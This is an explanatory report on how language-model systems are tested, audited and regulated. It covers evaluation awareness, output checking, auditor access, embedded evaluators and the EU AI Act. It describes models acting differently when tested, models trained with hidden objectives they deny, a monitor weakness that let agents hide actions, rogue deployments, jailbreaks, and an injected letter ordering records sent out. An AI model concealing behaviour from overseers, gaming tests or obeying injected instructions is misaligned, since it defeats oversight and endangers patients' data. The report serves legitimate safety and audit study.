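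Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They showed each record to a model and asked questions such as whether somebody needed the output or only wanted to measure the model. Depending on the model, a randomly chosen test record got a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones.

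These scores depend on the details of the method. For example, when six models judged records of real use written by different models, all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can spot a test when prompted to look for one may never consider the question unless asked. This upper bound assumes the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not test.

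Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

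Models' refusal rates may vary with the kind of test they say they recognize. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models refused 3.94 percentage points more often after writing that a request looked like a safety test. The increase was 0.77 points after they wrote that it looked like a test of ability, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn against treating either increase as causal, because the responses they compared may have differed in other ways.

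Auditors can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own tests, but says models probably sometimes notice without writing it down. Frequent remarks of this kind can make a whole assessment unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason.

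A hospital can give a new version of a model few signs that it is being tested by running it silently on live notes while doctors continue to use the old process. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also try adjusting its internal state. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers did this to a model trained to behave differently in tests, and it then acted as it did with real users. Outsiders cannot make such adjustments to a closed model.

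### Checking outputs with ordinary software

The hospital can try to catch each failure instead of predicting how often a model will fail. Ordinary software can do this most reliably when the output is a program or a mathematical argument. A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects operations on the wrong kinds of data, such as adding a patient's name to a dose. If the programmers have defined the units as separate types, it also rejects adding milligrams to micrograms. The check typically takes seconds, but it would accept a program that multiplied the patient's weight by the wrong number.

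A proof checker can establish that a program meets a requirement for every input in a range, which a sample of tests cannot do. The hospital might require that a dose calculator never recommend more than 50 milligrams for any weight from 3 to 150 kilograms. The model writes the program and a formal proof that it meets this requirement, and the checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The hospital doesn't have to trust the model, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

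The main weakness is that the requirement itself may be wrong. If someone typed 500 instead of 50, the checker could approve a dangerous program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. They add that the software used for a proof can contain errors. Checking a proof usually takes little computation, but stating the requirement precisely takes expert work. Nobody has a formal definition of a good discharge summary, for example.

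For summaries, the hospital can use software that looks up each allergy, medicine and test result in the patient's record and blocks the summary if one is missing or a number differs. Unlike a check on citations, this can catch omissions. It costs almost nothing to run, but programmers have to write the rules and update them whenever the record system changes.

Such a comparison misses anything the record does not hold in a fixed field, such as an allergy a nurse typed into a free-text note. It may also accept "started metformin" when the record shows the patient stopped taking it, because the drug's name appears in both. Stricter rules catch more of these errors but block more good summaries. If the software wrongly blocked 2% of 1,000 good summaries a day, doctors would have to deal with 20 false alarms daily.

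### When the checker shares the model's mistakes

A second language model can look for errors that simple rules miss, such as a reversed meaning or an overlooked allergy mentioned in free text. It roughly doubles the computation if it is as large as the first model and processes as much text. But it may misread the same notes as the first.

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to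 fail on it too.

The effect can be large. In this invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 notes are hard to read, and both models do worse on those:

| Notes | Number | Summaries with an error | Share of errors the checker misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 5% | 4.5 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 55% | 60.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 32.5% | 65 |

Suppose the hospital tests the checker by planting errors evenly across all the notes. Only a tenth of the planted errors are in hard notes, so the checker misses 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10% of them. The hospital would then expect 20 of the model's 200 errors to get through. The actual number is 65, because more than half of the model's errors are in hard notes, where the checker misses 55% of errors.

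The checker is still useful, since it stops 135 of 200 errors. But the hospital should measure how often it misses errors the first model actually made, as well as planted ones. A checker from another developer may share fewer of the first model's mistakes, though the hospital would have to test this too. A short test can easily miss shared mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe a case in which two versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence would predict, yet a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal it.

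### Human review

A doctor reviewing summaries can notice faults that nobody anticipated, such as a joke recorded as a symptom, but her time is expensive. Reviewing 1,000 summaries a day at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, which is more than four doctors' full working days. If she reads only the summary, she may not notice a missing allergy, and reading the notes as well takes longer.

Reviewers can also rely too much on the output they are checking. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, copies of a model wrote analysis for the investigators, who took a while to catch some of the errors in it, possibly because they trusted it too much. This was one investigation under severe time pressure, so it doesn't show how often doctors would make the same mistake.

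Reviewers may find more errors if they form their own judgement before seeing an automatic analysis. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task in this order. They marked 249 tasks as broken, while the automatic process, followed by a researcher's final check, marked 200. OpenAI did not test whether the order caused the difference. A hospital could ask doctors to list a patient's allergies from the notes before they open the summary, at least for a sample of patients.

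Other checks leave the doctor fewer errors to find, which can make her attention more likely to lapse. The hospital can measure this by planting errors in her ordinary work at a realistic rate, and removing any she misses before the summary reaches a patient.

### When a check can replace evidence about the tool

Under EASA's rule for AI tools in aviation, a tool might not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A hospital could verify a dose this way by having ordinary software recalculate it from the patient's record every time. It would struggle to do the same for a whole summary. The comparison with the record is independent of the model but covers only some of the content. A second model can check all the content but may make the same mistakes as the first, and a doctor who sees only the summary cannot verify what it leaves out. For anything these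 checks do not cover, the hospital still needs evidence about the system that wrote the summary.

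## What auditors need to see and what they are shown

The developer holds most of the evidence about how it built and tested a model. A hospital can read what the developer publishes or rely on an auditor who has seen more. But the developer decides what to show the auditor and what she may publish, which limits both what she can establish and what the hospital can learn from her.

### What developers publish

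A system card usually reports a model's scores on tests of ability, its behaviour in safety tests, any help it could give with dangerous work such as cyberattacks, and the safeguards the developer has added. Some cards also discuss tests by outsiders such as METR, but the developer decides what to include. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. If a card says that a model answered 95% of medical questions correctly, a hospital may not know whether the model had one attempt at each question or ten.

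The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on how much they disclose about how they build their main model, what it can do and how people use it, using 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, but the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek, so the fall does not reflect only a change in openness. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. The index rewards disclosure whatever its content, so a company could earn points by accurately describing poor practices.

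Brundage and colleagues don't think publishing more would be enough. Some details are legitimately confidential because they would help attackers or competitors, and many others take an expert to interpret. Investors face a similar problem with company accounts, so they rely on auditors who can see confidential books and publish a conclusion.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can do with different kinds of access. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the system, to the familiar black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The table gives one question about the hospital's summaries that each kind of access would help an auditor answer.

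| The auditor receives | Type of access | A question she can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to her queries | Black-box | How often does the model omit an allergy from these 3,000 notes? |
| Token probabilities | Grey-box | How close did the model come to omitting an allergy that it included? |
| Raw written reasoning | Grey-box | Did the model write that it would leave the allergy out? |
| Weights and internal states | White-box | Did the model represent the allergy while writing a summary that omitted it? |
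| Permission to train the model further | White-box | Can a little training bring out an ability that the model seemed to lack? |
| Training data, code and internal test results | Outside-the-box | Did the developer train the model on the test questions? |
| Interviews with staff | Outside-the-box | Which problems worried the engineers but never reached a report? |

Token probabilities can reveal differences between models that don't appear in their answers. Suppose two models always pick the most probable token, and both include the penicillin allergy in a summary. At the point where the summary could either mention the allergy or omit it, one model gives mentioning it a probability of 99% and the other 51%. The summaries look equally safe, but a small change in the note could easily make the second model omit the allergy.

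An auditor needs the training records to find out whether the developer trained the model on the questions used to test it. She also needs the weights, so that she can run the model and see whether it memorised those questions.

Developers worry that giving auditors deep access could leak the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any procedure through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. Developers could also have auditors work in a secure room and bind them by contract. The worry is reasonable because attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

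### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue against relying on queries alone. Auditors cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss rare failures, such as those set off by a hidden trigger phrase. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If the system refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the model's answer. The hospital would want to know which, because it might later replace the filter.

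A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even when the developer is honest, a model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased.

White-box access makes the search for failures much more efficient. Suppose an auditor wants to change one token in a 20-token request so that the model ignores its safeguards. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million possible replacements, and with queries alone she must try them one by one. If she has the model's gradients, she can estimate in a single calculation how much each replacement would raise the probability of the forbidden answer, then try only the few hundred most promising. If this search finds no failure, she has better grounds for confidence in the model than if she had only guessed at replacements.

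Cen and Alur concluded in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also published in 2024, that auditors should always have at least black-box access. In their view, it strikes a good balance between protecting trade secrets and personal data and keeping audits efficient and easy to standardise. An auditor can put the same 3,000 notes to five suppliers' models and compare the results, however each model is designed. For access beyond queries, Cen and Alur proposed treating the audit as a test of a hypothesis and basing the decision on what the auditor needs to test it.

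The two papers are compatible on most points, since Casper and colleagues do not call queries useless and Cen and Alur do not call them sufficient for every purpose. Queries may well be enough to check a claim about how often a system fails on ordinary notes. The case for deeper access is much stronger when the claim is that a model has no hidden trigger, because that claim covers inputs nobody has thought of.

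### Experiments on the value of access

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tested how access affects an audit. They asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective, using the grader-exploiting model that Lindsey and colleagues later studied. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective through a mixture of sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

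This result supports deeper access, but it comes from only one model and four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the query-only team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment cannot show how much each helped.

*AuditBench* (2026) uses a much larger set of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only required querying the model, especially those in which another model generated a wide variety of prompts. Tools for reading the model's internals helped in some cases. The training method also mattered a great deal. Hidden behaviours were easier to detect in models that had learned them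 from written documents than in models that had learned them from examples of the behaviour.

*AuditBench* weakens the case for giving auditors access to weights, but not to training records. It also measures how well an AI agent uses the tools, which may be worse than a skilled person would. Several tools that worked well when the researchers tested them separately did not help the agent find more hidden behaviours.

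In both experiments, the researchers knew what they had hidden, whereas an auditor examining a commercial model does not know whether there is anything to find.

### Assurance levels and abstraction errors

A hospital that reads "independently audited" in a brochure cannot tell whether the auditor spent an afternoon with the public product or six months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The lowest is an audit of limited duration, and the highest would involve continuous verification.

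| Level | What the auditor can see and has to trust | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and risks across the company, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
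| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A higher-level audit costs more and exposes more secrets, so it is not always the better choice. A company using a model to sort its own meeting notes may need no more than AAL-1. The scale is most useful for keeping people from mistaking a modest audit for a thorough one. An auditor who finds no fault at AAL-1 has assumed that much of what the company told them was true.

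Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its computers, its management and the models it uses only internally. An auditor who draws a conclusion about the whole from one part commits what they call an abstraction error, which takes four forms.

Portfolio blindness means judging a company by some of its models and overlooking the others. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an example from Anthropic. The scores of its public models could support the view that progress had been steady apart from one jump, but adding the scores of its unreleased models shows otherwise.

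Configuration drift occurs when a system changes and people keep relying on an old finding about it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final configuration. Its earlier finding therefore did not establish whether the released product was safe.

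Non-compositional safety means that parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a hospital has one assistant that reads incoming letters and another that emails patients' records to other clinics. The first cannot send anything, and the second never sees outside letters, so both pass their tests. If the hospital connects them, a stranger could write a letter containing the instruction "send this patient's record to the following address", and the combined system might obey.

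Boundary mismatch occurs when a risk extends beyond the part of the system that the auditor examines. In summer 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. An auditor who examined only the agents' model would have missed it, because the fault was in the software around the model.

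Because systems change, Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include its assumptions and to expire when one of them no longer holds. A finding about a model's safeguards would expire when the developer changed the filters, much as the hospital's MOD-1 result expired with the old model version.

### METR's risk reports

Some outside reviewers assess a developer's own argument instead of testing the model afresh. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the sample size and the wording and coarseness of the questions, and said that accurate answers to such surveys are hard to get. The review did not show that Anthropic's conclusion was false, but it gave readers a reason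 for doubt that was not in the company's report.

METR then took a broader approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could plausibly have started a small one at the time, but lacked the means to make it very hard to stop.

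The companies could not veto the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, the terms left them considerable influence:

- Any company could leave without explanation at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
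- They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

The right to leave silently is a particular problem for readers, because the published report could look the same if a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR was finding and quit. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim when the claim was neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It needs good relations with developers to continue its work, and it says this affected both the design of the exercise and its judgement in individual cases, but it stands by its conclusions.

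METR held a further exercise from August to October 2026, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. Its 5 November report on Anthropic appears to be the result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and says that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

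The public cannot check much of this. METR stated that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, increasing the danger METR was warning about. His argument is plausible, but it means that Anthropic's development was auditable by METR on this point and not transparent to anyone else, so readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent.

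### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators within the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. An evaluator who receives a finished model can test only what the developer sends. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that an embedded evaluator could observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and question the staff. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

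Anthropic described its arrangements with METR on 15 October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

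| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

In tiers 2 and 3, a useful safeguard lets the evaluator publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. For example, if METR made ten findings and Anthropic removed three, readers might take the remaining seven for the whole result unless METR could say that three were missing and that it disagreed with their removal.

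OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

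OpenAI says the assessors may receive model snapshots, source code, training data and access to staff, depending on the task. Critics replied that this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which might well deter employees with complaints about their managers.

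Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve individual team members, and can withhold information from Apollo for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. OpenAI noted that METR's task would be narrower than METR had proposed. The company responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) fairly concludes that the partners are credible and the investigations valuable, but that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

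### Who controls publication

The companies had promised in September that evaluators would control what they published. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control in negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators might carry secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

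By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. It told Reuters that the original description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

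The review of OpenAI's monitoring system shows how much these terms matter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood Research had agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators reported weaknesses, and OpenAI says it has since repaired those affecting its working safeguards. The evaluators have not verified the repairs, so customers have only OpenAI's word for them.

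Some secrecy is justified because publishing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies such a period. A fixed delay is easy to defend because the findings eventually come out, but a permanent redaction is harder to defend when the information bears on the risk, as trade secrets often do. For example, a developer's training methods are commercially valuable and may also explain why its model misbehaves.

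### Who pays the auditor

Critics fear that AI auditors will be too generous, because the developer often chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to invite it back. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid the agencies to rate those bundles, and a bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. The agencies gave their highest rating to many bundles that later collapsed.

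Accenture's role at Anthropic has several of these features. Anthropic is funding the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that they also announced a joint business group in December 2025. Accenture could lose more than one contract if its evaluators report unfavourably, although none of this shows that they will be lenient.

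In September 2026, more than 100 researchers, later more than 200, signed a public letter setting minimum conditions for independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* summarises the conditions, which say that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems to conflict with the condition on other business. Even an evaluator that met all the conditions might soften its findings in the hope of being hired again, because its next contract may depend on them even if its current fee is fixed.

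METR takes no payment and runs on donations. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It does accept free access to models from the companies it evaluates. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's own account of the *Frontier Risk Report* suggests that access creates more dependence than money does. A developer cannot cut METR's budget, but it can decline to take part next time. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

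Anthropic agrees that in the long term the money for audits should come from a shared pool or from governments. Brundage and colleagues also suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people who move between auditors and developers to wait before starting the new job. They propose standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. They also propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, that would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

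If a shared fund paid for audits, developers would no longer pay their auditors directly, but they could still choose them unless someone else made the appointment. A body that inspects auditors could punish careless work, but it could not help a careful auditor whom the developer refused to admit. As long as access is voluntary, a developer can respond to a critical report by inviting a different auditor.

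## What laws and regulators require

Some laws and official guidance now require companies to produce or keep part of the evidence an auditor would want. Most of these requirements depend on what a company uses a system for, so the same language model can be strictly regulated in one use and hardly at all in another.

### When the EU's AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the broadest of these laws. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes systems built on language models. Its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways.

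Under the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Examples in the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. A system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by product safety law, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside assessment of that kind of product. Many medical devices fall into this group.

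A language model that assesses applicants' creditworthiness for a bank is a high-risk system, while an assistant like BankGPT, which only answers questions about mortgages, probably isn't. A hospital tool that recommends doses would probably count as a medical device. One that only drafts discharge summaries might not, although it could harm a patient by omitting an allergy.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July. Its explanatory recitals do not count components intended only for user assistance, convenience or efficiency as having a safety function. But the new definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure would endanger health or safety, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules just by describing its product as a convenience.

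Under certain conditions, a provider whose system has a listed use may conclude that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must then record its reasons, which the authorities can request, and register the system in an EU database.

### Documents and logs

The Act divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed and puts its own name on it, and the deployer, who uses it. A hospital that buys a finished assistant is a deployer. If the hospital commissions an assistant and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider and takes on more duties.

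The European Commission publishes the Act's current text article by article. Under *Article 11*, the provider of a high-risk system has to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier versions
- any pre-trained systems from other companies, and how the provider used or modified them
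- where relevant, the origin of the training data and how the provider selected and cleaned it
- test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- a description of how well the performance measures suit the system
- relevant changes the provider makes during the system's life

Such a file could be very useful to an auditor. The signatures show who vouched for each result. Having to justify the performance measures might also have revealed that the hospital's MOD-1 requirement wrongly combined two kinds of error that had different safeguards. But unlike NASA's rule, Annex IV does not require links from each requirement to a component and a test. A provider could probably comply with a long file that leaves the reader to work out which test covers which requirement.

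*Article 18*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it does not entitle the hospital to read it.

The rules on logs are looser. *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the provider must judge what level of traceability suits the purpose. It might leave out the wording of the instructions in force, the record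 that mattered most in the mortgage complaint.

*Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Banks must keep theirs with the records that financial law already requires.

Suppose a hospital's high-risk system omits an allergy from a summary, and the patient has a reaction eight months later. The supplier must still have its test reports for the version that wrote the summary, but the hospital may have deleted the log showing which version that was after keeping it for six months. An authority could argue afterwards that six months was too short for this purpose.

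A log can also omit what people did with an output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion over who is responsible for what, or to ineffective human oversight. For example, a log might show that a doctor signed a note but not that she had it open for only four seconds. The concern is sound, but the legal argument is less certain, because the Act requires logs to identify human reviewers in biometric systems and has no such rule for other systems.

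### How much a system must explain

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the human oversight it needs. For example, a provider that knew its assistant was less accurate on very long notes would have to tell the hospital using it.

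The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which allows for systems that offer no such information. Annex IV, however, requires a description of the system's general logic and "the relevance of the different parameters". If "parameters" meant the individual weights, no provider of a language model could comply, so regulators will presumably accept a description of the design.

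Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank might do this by telling an applicant that a model summarised her finances and that a loan officer then refused the loan because of her existing debts. The bank would not have to explain how the model produced the summary.

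These articles fit the weak form of the claim that assurance requires transparency. They require records and information that let someone check a provider's claims, but they do not require anyone to understand the model's internal computation before using it.

### Duties of the model's developer

The hospital's supplier usually builds on another company's model, so it cannot document how that model was trained. *Article 53* therefore requires developers of general-purpose models to document the training, testing and results, whatever the model's eventual use, and to provide this documentation to the authorities on request. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. This second duty is subject to trade secret protection, which could become a common reason for withholding details about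 training.

The public gets only a summary of the training content. It has to be "sufficiently detailed", but an auditor could rarely tell from it whether the developer trained the model on a particular medical test.

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A developer can qualify without publishing its training data, although it must still publish the training summary. A software firm building on such a model may receive less documentation than it would for a closed one.

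| Record | Who produces or keeps it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file on a high-risk system | Provider, for ten years | National authorities and any outside assessor |
| Instructions for use | Provider | Deployer |
| Automatic logs | Deployer, for at least six months if it controls them | Deployer, and authorities investigating the system |
| Technical file on a general-purpose model | Model developer | Authorities, on request |
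| Information for companies building on the model | Model developer | Those companies |
| Summary of training content | Model developer | Everyone |

### Who checks, and from when

Most providers of systems on the Annex III list will assess their own compliance. According to the Omnibus, only biometric systems on that list currently involve notified bodies, the organisations that EU governments authorise to assess products. A company that sells a language model for screening job applicants can therefore declare its system compliant without outside testing, and authorities can examine the file later.

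Medical devices more often go through a notified body. The Omnibus also lists the technologies for which these bodies can seek authorisation. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers AI agents. This should keep a body that knows only conventional medical software from assessing a language model.

Supervision is also split between the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It can demand information, carry out inspections and impose fines. If a company resists, the AI Office can add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. National authorities supervise most other systems. If a hospital's assistant comes from an independent software firm, a national authority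 oversees the assistant and the AI Office oversees the underlying model.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the necessary standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Under this exemption, a provider that sells a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

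The amended article does not settle whether replacing a system's language model is a significant change, which would end this exemption. Suppose a firm starts selling a credit-assessment system in November 2027 and replaces its model the following spring. If the replacement is a significant change, the exemption will expire quickly for this and most other language model systems, because suppliers replace models often. If it is not, a provider could change most of a system's behaviour without ever having to write the technical file.

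### Aviation

Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into account when it writes aviation rules. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* sets out the work in stages. The agency first proposes a general framework and acceptable ways of complying with it, then adapts the rules for particular fields, including airworthiness, air traffic control and drones.

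EASA proposed the framework in November 2025 in NPA 2025-07. It covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team. According to Unmanned Airspace, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning for a later extension. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the framework leaves scope for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring the framework into the rules for each field.

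The draft third issue of EASA's concept paper, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds advanced automation, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. The draft reportedly also allows language models in less critical tasks, so they are included in EASA's draft guidance but not yet in its proposed rules.

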